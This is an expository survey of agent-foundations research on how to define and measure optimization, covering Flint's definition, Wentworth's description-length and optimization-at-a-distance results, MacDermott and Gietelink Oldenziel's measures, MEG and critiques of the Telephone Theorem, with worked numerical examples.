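A rule that identified the agent from the current board alone would remove the need for a list. Biehl, in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, shows why this fails even for a single kind of glider. Two gliders can travel one behind the other, spaced so that in 17 steps the rear one will have the position and shape that the front one has now. Both are then possible states of the same glider, and the board alone doesn't determine which is its present state. Krakovna and Kumar's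 initial mask does, because it marks one of them at the start. So a definition that depends on how the same object would fare elsewhere does need a boundary around that object, though the boundary can be temporary and can move.

### Choosing a model of change

The eater also depends on Life's rules being irreversible, unlike those of real physics. Different boards can lead to the same one, so the absorbed gliders leave no trace. Altair recommends trying reversible rules such as Critters, in which every board has exactly one predecessor. On a finite grid, a reversible rule must eventually return any board to its starting state. Altair infers that when two moving patterns collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area around the collision, because otherwise that area would be a finite world that never returned to its starting state. An eater under such rules could not simply make gliders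 disappear.

Altair adds that a finite, reversible world allows no long-term optimization, since it visits every state it can reach equally often. One reader objected that the starting state still affects which states the world can reach. That is true, but the starting state does not make the world settle into a smaller set of states afterwards, which Flint's definition requires.

Life is therefore one option among many, and Altair has compared the alternatives. A primer from 2022 starts with the basic definition of a dynamical system, which is a set of states and a rule that takes each state to a state in the same set. Life, a pendulum and a Turing machine all fit. Nothing in this definition determines which states are close together or how large a set of states is, and Flint's definition needs both to give meaning to "towards" and "smaller".

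Altair's *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* (2025) compares four richer kinds of model. Topological systems add a notion of closeness, which is needed to define an attractor. In Life, one could call two boards close if they agree on a large square around a fixed point. A board with only a glider left then gets closer and closer to the empty board, because the glider eventually leaves any given square. Under Krakovna and Kumar's definition, the same run never achieves "the board is empty", because the glider always has five live cells.

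Measure-preserving systems add a notion of size that stays constant as the system runs. Suppose a coin toss decides each cell of an infinite Life board. The boards with finitely many live cells then have a total probability of zero, so the eater's target and all its contexts with finitely many gliders have the same size, zero. Life's rules also don't preserve these probabilities, since the chance that a given cell is live falls from 50% to about 27% after one step. Much of the theory of measure-preserving systems concerns ergodicity, one of the difficult cases on Altair's earlier list, and other ways a system can mix up its states.

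Stochastic processes, in which even the complete past gives only probabilities for what comes next, are nearly interchangeable with measure-preserving systems. The last kind of model, from computability theory, is a machine with a finite set of instructions and an unlimited tape. Altair does not try to choose one best model, because different models will fit AI systems in different circumstances and theorems about each could be useful.

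None of the four systems is "open" in its usual form, so nothing outside the system can act on it. To let an agent act on one, researchers must first modify it to accept outside input. This puts an agent boundary into the model for the whole run, whereas Krakovna and Kumar's mask needs one only at the start.

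## How much optimization is taking place?

Flint's definition classifies a system as either optimizing or not. His three scales of robustness, duality and retargetability compare optimizing systems, but they do not measure how much each one optimizes. With a numerical measure, researchers could track whether a network was becoming a stronger optimizer during training. They could also accept the ball in the valley as an optimizer while showing that it optimizes very little. Flint had asked Ngo for a measure of this kind.

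Measuring how much optimization took place requires a baseline. In a theory with an agent, the baseline is the other actions the agent could have taken. Without an agent boundary there is no list of actions, so researchers compare what happened with a reference distribution, as Yudkowsky's measure already did. A reference distribution also gives every set of states a probability, which serves as the set's size. Krakovna and Kumar had no such measure of size for their sets of Life boards.

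### Utility as a code

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects optimization to description length. A code assigns a string of bits to each possible state of the world. The average string is shortest when more common states get shorter strings, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter e. If state x has probability q(x), its ideal string is −log₂ q(x) bits long, so a state with probability 1/8 gets three bits.

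Wentworth treats optimization as changing the world to shorten its description under fixed probabilities Q, whereas people normally choose Q to match the world. If Q gives a high probability to states that contain a finished house, those states have short descriptions, while states with piles of timber instead have long ones. Builders who turn the timber into a house therefore shorten the description of the world.

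Any utility function can supply the Q. If u(x) is the utility of state x, let

q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of a state's name is then

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since log₂ Z is the same for every state, each extra unit of utility shortens a state's description by one bit. Averaged over the states' actual probabilities, the description length is log₂ Z minus the expected utility. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length. Conversely, any distribution Q defines a utility function, log₂ q(x).

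For example, let three states A, B and C have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Then 2^u(x) is 1, 2 and 4, so Z is 7 and the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The names are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits long. If the three states are equally likely to occur, the expected utility is 1 and the expected length is 1.81 bits. An action that makes them occur with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 raises the expected utility to 1.6 and cuts the expected length to 1.21 bits.

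The expected length also splits into two parts:

expected length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the distribution of the world's actual states, H(P) is its entropy, and D is the KL divergence. (Wentworth's post prints P and Q in the other order, which a reader corrected in a review.) Optimizing therefore means making the world more predictable and more like Q. When the three states are equally likely, H(P) is 1.58 bits and D is 0.22 bits.

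An optimizer that can change both parts will not stop when the world matches Q, because matching Q gives an average of 1.38 bits, while always producing C gives 0.81. The task reduces to making the world look like Q only when the entropy is fixed. Wentworth suggests that thermodynamics is a case where the entropy is fixed, and shows how to convert other problems to this form. If someone can decide a result by tossing a coin or rolling a die, we can suppose that both always happen and that we record both results. The person then chooses only which result to use, and the entropy is 3.58 bits either way.

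The result holds without a separate optimizer. Wentworth counts any change of conditions that shortens the expected description as a step of optimization, and the steps can be successive moments of a dynamical system. However, the result requires a finite world, or at least a finite Z. If every paperclip adds one unit of utility and there is no limit to their number, Z is infinite and Q does not exist. We can still say that a world with one more paperclip has a description one bit shorter, but neither description has a definite length.

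### Doubling the utilities

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel hoped for a theory of optimization like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures information in bits regardless of the subject. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they accepted Wentworth's equivalence but thought it was too exact to provide such a measure.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences and choices unchanged, but it changes the code.

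| State | Utility | Code length | Doubled utility | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.81 bits | 0 | 4.39 bits |
| B | 1 | 1.81 bits | 2 | 2.39 bits |
| C | 2 | 0.81 bits | 4 | 0.39 bits |

The gaps between neighbouring lengths have grown from one bit to two, so the action that saved 0.6 bits now saves 1.2, even though neither the action nor the preferences have changed. These bits are just units of utility, so they cannot measure how much optimization occurred.

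Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the outcomes, but that order does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post in the same online discussion, describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and suggests that such an AI is not one to fear.

As a compromise, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculated what fraction of the default expected utility came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If A, B and C have utilities 0, 1 and 2 and are equally likely by default, C supplies two-thirds of the total, so reaching C scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. Doubling the utilities does not change the score.

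But suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. Measured from this new worst outcome, A, B and C are worth 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, so C supplies only about a third of the total and its score rises to 1.58 bits. An impossible outcome has nearly tripled the score. (The post describes the score as falling towards nothing in such cases. Its formula in fact approaches Yudkowsky's score, which for C is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.)

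### Six requirements and what they allow

After this failure, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's *Optimisation Measures* (2023) set six formal requirements for a measure of optimization. The score depends on the reference distribution (which they call the default distribution), the distribution achieved, and a utility function.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A tiny change in the inputs makes only a tiny change in the score |
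| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score alone |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | The score is 0 if the achieved distribution is worth exactly as much as the default |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score |
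| Convex-linearity | A random mixture of two results scores the weighted average of their scores |

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should show something that is hard to see from the utility function itself, just as information shows something that is hard to see from probability itself.

They proved that the six formal requirements leave almost no room for the seventh. Convex-linearity means that the score of a distribution is the average of some score s(x) given to each single outcome. Strict monotonicity means that ranking distributions by their average s gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so s is the utility function with a new unit and a new zero. The fourth requirement then fixes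 the zero, which leaves

score = c × (expected utility achieved − expected utility by default)

where c is a positive number that must halve whenever the utilities double. One choice for c is 1 divided by the gap in utility between two fixed outcomes. Using the best and worst, the action that raised expected utility from 1 to 1.6 scores 0.6/2 = 0.3, and it still scores 0.3 after doubling.

(The six requirements are consistent only if we leave out the utility function that rates every outcome alike. Halving the utilities over and over brings any utility function as close as we like to that one without changing the score, but there the score has to be 0.)

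MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that c might depend on the default distribution and the utilities in some illuminating way, so they call the result moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven requirements. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested a sensible c, which measures the gain in standard deviations of utility under the default distribution. The action in the example then scores 0.73, which is usable but is still the gain in expected utility in different units.

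Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. Always reaching the middle outcome gives an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Choosing between the worst and best outcomes with a fair coin gives an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the measure is for. One reader of *Optimisation Measures* imagined wanting to maximize income and choosing between a menial job and robbing someone at gunpoint without being caught. The reader saw no reason to count the robbery as less optimization just because the job pays more. Someone replying in the same thread agreed, but suggested that people may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The six requirements likewise credit only useful optimization. To measure how difficult a result was to bring about,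 one should probably drop the fourth and fifth requirements. There is little need for a new measure of how well a result serves a goal.

### The least disturbance that would have done as well

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on embedded agency, proposed a measure that combines difficulty with value. Garrabrant starts with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, whatever anyone wants. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the disturbance,

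score = the smallest D(P′‖P₀) among all P′ worth at least as much as the distribution achieved

where P₀ is the default distribution.

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and only the first has any value. Optimization changes their probabilities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which is 1.12 bits from the default. The probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same expected value but are 1.02 bits from the default, so the score is 1.02 bits. The other 0.10 bits come from making the second outcome more likely than the third, which adds no value.

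The formula in *Optimisation Measures* has P₀ and P′ the other way round. Read literally, it gives the achieved odds an infinite score because they rule out an outcome that was possible by default. It also gives an infinite score for making the first outcome certain, which scores 1.58 bits in the order used here, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure.

Garrabrant's measure meets every formal requirement except convex-linearity. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default. Making the first certain scores 1.58 bits and doing nothing scores 0, so convex-linearity would require a coin toss between the two to score 0.79 bits. The toss gives the outcomes odds of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which score only 0.33 bits. Without convex-linearity, single outcomes don't have scores, so the measure resembles entropy without a counterpart to the information in a single event. For actions that make matters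 worse, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative score, whose size is the least disturbance needed to get back to something as good as the default.

This proposal is the best of those considered at distinguishing large effects from effects that achieve a goal. A storm that flattens a town has a large effect but scores nothing against the goal of keeping the town standing. However, the measure does not capture the robustness that is central to Flint's definition. A result that would survive a perturbation scores the same as one that would not, provided the perturbation does not occur and the default distribution does not account for it.

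### Whose probabilities?

All of these scores except Wentworth's depend on the reference distribution. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to tidy a room and believes that without it the chance of a tidy room is 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, found this sort of measure strange. Anyone who understands the robot expects a tidy room, so learning more about an optimizer seems to make it less of one, and somebody who knew everything would find no optimizers.

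The defence was that the 11 bits compare the world with the robot to the world without it. Learning more about the robot does not change this number, and becoming more certain that the room would otherwise stay messy increases it. Anyone who objects to imaginary worlds can run an experiment instead. They can put the robot in a messy room and record the result, then restore the mess and record what happens without the robot.

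Once someone has chosen a control, the experiment gives an objective score. But different controls, such as an empty room, a robot that is switched off or a robot that moves at random, could give different scores. The experiment also needs a part that can be removed. Flint's tree has no such part, so the whole tree would have to be removed, which requires deciding where the tree ends and the soil begins.

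The same difficulty arises when the control exists only in someone's head. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. To score the driving, he might imagine the friend turning at random at every junction, even though he actually expects any route the friend picks to reach the airport. According to a passage quoted under *Optimisation Measures*, he has to ignore the friend's competence while keeping what he knows about the streets, and a general method for doing this would probably need a way to detect agents.

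Another participant in the earlier discussion objected that the score depends too much on circumstances. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the two places need different reference distributions, and finding the right one is "the entire problem, basically". A third participant thought choosing a reference distribution was unavoidable, because a measure that seems to do without one is equivalent to a measure that uses a particular distribution. For instance, Yudkowsky's version that counts outcomes treats them all as equally likely.

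In *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, Daniel Herrmann and three co-authors accept that the probabilities belong to an observer and apply this to Flint's definition as well. The system follows only one path through its configuration space. The other states are possibilities, and Herrmann and one co-author hold that possibility, like probability, is always relative to what somebody knows. A "small" target set is then one that some observer finds improbable. On this view, Flint's definition and Yudkowsky's are roughly equivalent. The view also answers the objection that adding a useless register can inflate a score, since the observer has no reason to include the register in their picture of the system.

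But it makes Baker's puzzle sharper. An observer who learns that a system contains an optimizer will expect the system to reach the target, so the target is no longer improbable and the system no longer meets the definition. Herrmann was inclined to use probabilities that assume no optimizer is present, at least where its presence is only one possibility, but admitted that this does not define an optimizing system.

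A reader suggested measuring optimization by low entropy in the final state instead of by the smallness of the target. But when states vary continuously, entropy depends on the units. If a ball's position is equally likely to be anywhere along half a metre, its entropy is −1 bit measured in metres and 5.64 bits measured in centimetres. Correcting for the units requires a reference distribution, just as measuring the target's size does.

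So a score depends on both the system and the reference distribution. We can use scores to compare two versions of one robot in one room, but not to rank a tree against a robot, because nothing in either system determines a common reference distribution.

### Orderings for optimizers, utilities for agents

Altair first tried to define the amount of optimization in terms of utility. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) considered the rate at which expected utility grows, and Altair tentatively divided that rate by the current expected utility. The result depends on the zero point of the utility scale. Going from 1 to 1.6 is a gain of 60%, but if we add 10 to every utility, the same change is from 11 to 11.6, a gain of about 5%.

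Altair later dropped utilities from the definition. Commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair describes optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering, which records only which states rank above which. Gradient descent moves to a lower value without any measure of how much a given reduction is worth. Natural selection also works without such a measure, as mutations occur and some of the organisms die.

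Choosing between uncertain results requires utilities. Let A, B, C, D and E be five states in rising order. One option gives B with a probability of 30% and D with 70%, and the other gives A with 40% and E with 60%. The order alone doesn't determine which option is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second option is better, with an expected value of 3, and if E is worth 3.5, it is worse, with 2.1. Altair therefore reserves utility functions for agents, which predict the results of their actions and have to weigh them.

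This division suits Flint's approach. Altair treats optimization as something a whole system does, so the account needs no line between agent and environment. Sometimes one part of the system is responsible for the optimization, and researchers can then separate that part and study what it would do elsewhere.

Not everyone in the discussion accepted such a clean split. One participant noted that gradient descent can be described as minimizing a utility locally. Another imagined a hill where balls end up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and thought those frequencies might serve as something like utilities. Altair replied that the theory so far covers only deterministic systems, where each state leads to a single path, so "how often" has no meaning. That is a serious restriction, since most of the systems researchers worry about face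 uncertainty.

An ordering of states also doesn't measure how much optimization takes place, so Altair counts the bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. This is Yudkowsky's calculation with the preferences removed. If eight states are equally likely, the fourth best scores 1 bit and the best scores 3 bits, so a system that moves from the fourth best to the best gains 2 bits. These gains add up along a path, a property that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted but had not worked out for their own measures. The equal probabilities in this example are a reference distribution, which Altair's definition needs to measure how much a system optimizes but not to determine whether it does.

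*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises the related problem that an ordering of states gives no way to average over time. Suppose one system spends a day in the best state and nine days in the worst, and another spends all ten days in the second best. An ordering only allows comparisons such as the best, worst or median day, and somebody has to choose among them. Judging by the worst day, for example, rewards a system that merely stops things from getting worse. The post suggests Altair's bits as one way to solve this, which again requires a probability distribution.

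### Measuring a decision instead

Since 2023, work on these questions has mostly returned to agents. *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* (2023) uses Wentworth's equivalence to treat a utility function as a target distribution for the future. An ideal agent then brings its model into line with the past it has observed and the future into line with its target. The paper applies Wentworth's result, but to an agent with inputs and outputs.

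*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses the degree of goal-directedness rather than the amount of optimization. It defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which adapts a method for inferring goals from behavior. MEG tests how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it serves a certain utility function. The paper's running example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and then moves towards it or away.

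Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we guess at random, we give each move a probability of one half, and our log loss is 1 bit per prediction. If we assume that the mouse wants cheese but pursues it imperfectly, we can give the right probabilities of 80% and 20%, and our average loss falls to 0.72 bits. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

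MEG avoids the problem with Wentworth's bits. The hypothesis includes a setting for how strongly the mouse responds to differences in utility, and the calculation uses whichever setting best predicts the mouse's moves. If we double the value of the cheese, the best setting halves and the score stays at 0.28 bits. The reference distribution is also easier to justify, because it is a random choice among the moves open to the mouse. However, MEG does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance, so a mouse that always flees the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always pursues it.

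MacDermott and colleagues can calculate the score for a known utility function, for a family of candidate functions, or for a set of variables that the decision might be about. In each case someone must first specify which variable is the decision and which moves were available. This is easy for a mouse in a grid but not for Flint's tree, because MEG gets its reference distribution from the list of available moves, and an agent boundary supplies that list.

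## What does Wentworth mean by optimization at a distance?

Wentworth accepts a division like the one between the mouse and its grid, but tries to make its exact position unimportant. In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), he represents the world as a causal graph, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. He divides the graph into an agent and its environment. Arrows from the agent to the environment are actions, and arrows in the other direction are observations. The actions steer some of the variables towards particular values.

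### Three problems with the cut

A cut around a human body produces far too many actions. Molecules in Wentworth's hair constantly collide with air molecules, and each collision is an arrow across the boundary, although nobody would call it an action. Ignoring all small interactions does not solve this. One reader noted that viruses are small but can have large effects, and Wentworth agreed that the physical size of an interaction is an imperfect guide to its importance.

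People also move the agent's boundary, so no single physical surface matches what they mean by the agent. While driving, Wentworth often identifies with the car instead of his body, and he thinks the same flexibility lets someone who loses a limb stop identifying with it.

Finally, someone could draw the cut around a rock and call everything it does an action. The rock would then count as optimizing its own actions, because its goal could be defined as whatever it does, and so would any other object. Flint had the same worry about utility functions.

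Wentworth's solution is to count only the optimization of things far from the optimizer. Two parts of the graph are far apart when many layers of variables lie between them. If he is planning a party, his present actions are far from the party, and the layers could be the states of the world at each moment in between. Distance is measured in steps of cause and effect, so a reward that a learning program will receive in an hour is far from its present action even if both occur inside one computer. There are usually many ways to draw the layers, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

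### What survives many layers

To find out what can cross many layers, Wentworth uses his earlier result, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. If M₀ is the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later versions, each version depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It can't increase along the line, because each player learns about M₀ only through the previous player. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and the loss at each step eventually becomes tiny. Far along the line, any information about M₀ that remains passes from player to player almost perfectly.

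Perfect transmission is a strong requirement. Two neighbouring versions carry exactly the same information about M₀ only if some feature of one always equals some feature of the other:

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

This shared feature must also contain everything that either version reveals about M₀. In the game, the length of the message could be such a feature if every player always preserved it. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay constant, while collisions scramble the details of each molecule's motion. Wentworth calls the surviving information an abstract summary.

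A feature can also survive through many unreliable copies. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, throwing away the old strings each round. Every cut adds an independent random error of about 1 mm. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and a typical one is off by about 3.2 mm. Their average length is off by only about 1 mm because the errors mostly cancel, and it would be just as accurate after a thousand rounds. If there were only one string in each round, the typical error after a thousand rounds would be about 32 mm.

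Wentworth pictures an optimizer as a phased array, a group of small antennas controlled together so that their waves add up to one strong wave. Similarly, many small actions, each too weak to matter alone, can combine to have an effect far away.

### A boundary that can move

Wentworth then redefines an agent's actions as the part of its outgoing influence that reaches whatever it is optimizing, and its observations as the part of that target's influence that reaches the agent. Collisions between hair and air therefore don't count as actions or observations, except through a few summary variables such as temperature and pressure.

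Moving the cut now makes little difference to the effects far away. Suppose a woman is driving to a wedding. If the cut is at her skin, the outgoing arrows include the force of her hands on the wheel, and if it is around the car, they include the grip of the tyres on the road. The effects on the wedding three hours later, such as when she arrives and who she brings, are the same in both cases.

The agent doesn't have to be one compact object either. In *Distributed Decisions* (2022), Wentworth describes a company in which a cashier in New York State knows nothing about station 13 on the assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends an extra 10 cents per item, the cashier has to charge customers about 10 cents more. The company's decisions affect one another mainly through a few totals, such as money spent and items made.

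Wentworth's definition loosens the agent boundary but does not remove it. He acknowledges that moving the cut to a completely different part of the world may pick out a different agent, and the definition does not determine which part to start from. He suggests that we could stop tying the boundary to any particular cut, but influence still has to start somewhere for "far away" to mean anything. Under *Distributed Decisions*, he says his posts have not established what makes a surviving influence an action instead of an observation. He also has no precise answer to "conserved over what?", since information can survive over time, space or some more abstract kind of distance.

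Leon Lang, who has worked on the mathematics of the Telephone Theorem, imagined a laser that sends the text of the Bible into space. The message might stay intact indefinitely without ever hitting anything. Lang thought this would probably count as optimization under Wentworth's definition, which would then cover lasting influence that has no evident target.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The Telephone Theorem does not guarantee that the summary will be small. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the summary is the whole message. The same is true of a deterministic world with reversible laws, where information about the start never disappears. For the box of gas, Wentworth relies on chaos to amplify quantum uncertainty. Without such randomness, information disappears only if the layers leave out part of the world, and somebody has to choose what to leave out, as in Flint's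 definition.

One commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics interesting but "pretty tautological". The commenter also noted that the theorem fixes M₀ and describes what information about it remains in ever more distant layers. The theorem doesn't establish which nearby details can be safely ignored when predicting many different distant things.

Nobody in this debate disputes the proof of the Telephone Theorem. Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves it for variables with finitely many possible values. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) also give a formal proof and criticise the larger research programme, in which Wentworth hopes to show that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts because the same summaries are useful to all of them. They objected that there had been no major experiments almost two years after he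 announced a project to test this. Wentworth replied that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the idea, though not always in a form others could easily assess, and was still working out the details.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar hope at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher in a 2023 review. He explained the appeal with a box of gas. After a long time, the best prediction of one molecule's velocity depends only on the average energy, unless the predictor can track the whole gas exactly. Concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be similarly hard to improve on, so that an AI would share them with people. But Soares objected that one of Wentworth's theorems about such concepts requires infinitely many variables, while there are only finitely many windows. He thought the Telephone Theorem had the same fault, because its conclusion holds in the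 infinite limit and does not arise from sensible statements about finite cases. Soares liked the research direction but felt that Wentworth's descriptions overstated the mathematical results.

Wentworth accepted part of this. He said his estimate of how widely his results applied had been at a peak when he and Soares discussed them, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite approximations. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. A researcher who had regularly asked Wentworth about his progress reported never feeling misled.

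Part of the Telephone Theorem has a finite version. If a line of 100 players starts with 1 bit of information, the players together lose at most 1 bit, so at least 50 of them lose no more than 0.02 bits each. The result is weak because it doesn't identify those players or guarantee that any information reaches the end. *Natural abstractions*, a page in an online survey of alignment research, lists newer work on the underlying programme, including a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on concepts that stay stable across different ways of describing the world.

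### Optimizing nearby and optimizing far away

Even a perfect theorem about summaries would not show that optimizing at a distance excludes anything. Wentworth had raised this doubt himself when Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, first suggested to him that distance might matter. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the expected value of u(X), where X is something far away. A technique called dynamic programming works backwards through the layers and gives each action A a value of its own:

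u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

The notation do(A) means that someone sets the action to A, rather than observes that it is A. If inviting friends raises the chance of a good party from 20% to 90%, and a good party is worth 10, then u′ is 9 for inviting them and 2 for not inviting them. An agent that maximizes u′ makes the same choices as one that maximizes the expected value of u. Optimizing something distant is therefore equivalent to optimizing one's own actions, which is what the rock does.

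Wentworth answers that any system optimizes something nearby, but not every case of optimizing nearby matches a case of optimizing far away. Suppose four of eight buttons turn on a lamp on a distant hill and the other four do nothing. Someone who cares only about the buttons can rank them in 40,320 ways without ties. Someone who cares only about the lamp must treat the four working buttons as equal, and the other four as equal too. Most preferences about the buttons therefore match no preference about the lamp. Shimi recalled a similar counting argument, that there are more ways to optimize nearby than to optimize one particular thing far away.

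The reply is right, but the distinction it draws is weaker than it seems. Suppose the only choice is between sending a 0 and a 1 through a very noisy line. As long as the message has any effect on what arrives, a preference for sending 1 matches a preference for receiving 1. Even if the effect is only one part in a billion, the utility function's values can be large enough to make up for it, because utility has no fixed scale. The existence of a suitable utility function therefore separates distant optimization from its absence only when influence disappears completely or several actions lead to the same result.

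Wentworth admitted that he had not shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others do not, and promised to do so in a later post. Neither of his next two posts on the subject proves this. *Distributed Decisions* says, without argument, that a utility function over his evening and its surroundings would describe him well and a rock badly. The other post comes closer by proving a theorem that measures how much influence arrives at a distance.

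### Bits disappear on the way

The theorem counts bits of optimization by KL divergence, as in Wentworth's example of the marble in the box. Let M₀ be the optimizer's own outputs and M₁, M₂ and so on the layers between it and its target. For each layer k, let Pₖ be the actual distribution and Qₖ the reference distribution. The theorem is

D(Pₖ₊₁‖Qₖ₊₁) ≤ D(Pₖ‖Qₖ)

Bits of optimization can therefore stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but they can't rise.

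The proof assumes that only the optimizer differs between the two cases. Once we know the state of layer k, the next layer has the same probabilities with the optimizer as without it. Now consider layers k and k + 1 as a pair. The divergence of a pair equals the divergence of one member plus the average divergence that remains in the other once we know that member. We can calculate it in either order:

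D(pair) = D(Pₖ‖Qₖ) + 0

D(pair) = D(Pₖ₊₁‖Qₖ₊₁) + R

The remainder in the top line is zero because layer k + 1 follows from layer k in the same way in both cases. The remainder R is a divergence, so it can't be negative. Since the two lines are equal, the bits at layer k + 1 can't exceed those at layer k.

Suppose an optimizer outputs a single binary digit and always makes it 1, whereas in the reference case 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each layer copies the digit from the previous layer but flips it 10% of the time.

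| Layers crossed | Chance that the digit is 1 | Bits with 10% flips | Bits with perfect copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 0.008 | 1 |

The remainder R accounts for the 0.47 bits lost at the first layer. With the optimizer, the original digit was certainly a 1, whichever digit arrives. In the reference case, the original was a 1 with probability 90% if a 1 arrives and 10% if a 0 arrives. The average divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits.

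An optimizer can protect its influence by using more bits at the start. If it sends five copies of the digit, each through its own three noisy layers, a majority vote at the far end gives 1 about 90% of the time. This yields 0.54 bits at the far end instead of 0.20, but uses 5 bits at the start instead of 1. The theorem also holds at every layer of a finite chain, so Soares's objection about infinite limits doesn't apply to it.

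The table also partly demonstrates what Wentworth had promised to show, because influence fades in one column and lasts in the other. But the optimizer is the same in both columns and only the layers differ, so whether something optimizes at a distance depends on the world around it as well as on the thing itself. This fits Flint's view, which assigns optimization to whole systems.

A reader recognized the theorem as a standard result from an information theory textbook. If every state is equally likely in the reference case, at every layer, the theorem becomes a version of the second law of thermodynamics, in which order that somebody creates tends to fade. The same reader found a missing assumption, that the layers follow the order of cause and effect. Some arrows in Wentworth's diagram point back from later layers to earlier ones. If the noisy digit passes from the optimizer to the far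 layer first and only then to the near one, the far layer has 0.53 bits and the near one 0.32, so the bits rise with distance. The proof fails here because the reversed link is not the same with the optimizer as without it. Wentworth had thought that backward arrows should not matter, because one can reverse every arrow in a chain without changing the probabilities it describes.

### An idle player and a few lines of code

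A reader named Daniel used the theorem to ask how much one person could achieve in an online game. Suppose the game accepts 10,000 inputs a second, each a button pressed or not. In an hour, the player makes 36 million binary choices. Daniel reasoned that if the player can reliably make everyone in the game fall over dead at once, that event must already have had a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000.

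The bound assumes that the reference player presses buttons at random. A commenter called tgbrooks objected that online games don't press random buttons when somebody walks away from the keyboard. The obvious reference is an absent player, who presses nothing. Any press then has a reference probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound rules out nothing. With random presses the bound is finite, but tgbrooks found it uninformative, because if every sequence of presses already had probability p, then whatever the player brings about obviously had at least that probability.

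Random presses also give strange scores, as does pressing nothing. A player who leaves the keyboard alone for an hour produces one exact sequence, with every button unpressed. That output counts as 36 million bits of optimization, which is the most that even the most skilful player could score.

Another reader suggested using a player who acts on instinct as the reference, perhaps by modelling how ordinary people play. A player who behaves exactly as the model predicts would then score zero. Wentworth agreed that his current work doesn't cover where the reference distribution comes from, and that this is much the same question as where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. The theorem is valid for any reference, but whether it is useful depends on which one is chosen.

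In another example, someone sends a few lines of code to a remote server, and the code starts a superintelligence that reshapes the world. If the code is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters, a random string of that length would match it with probability 2^−1,000. The sender therefore applied at most 1,000 bits of optimization, however drastic the result. Wentworth accepted this, but added that the sender can't choose what the superintelligence will aim for without using more bits. For example, choosing one goal from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits.

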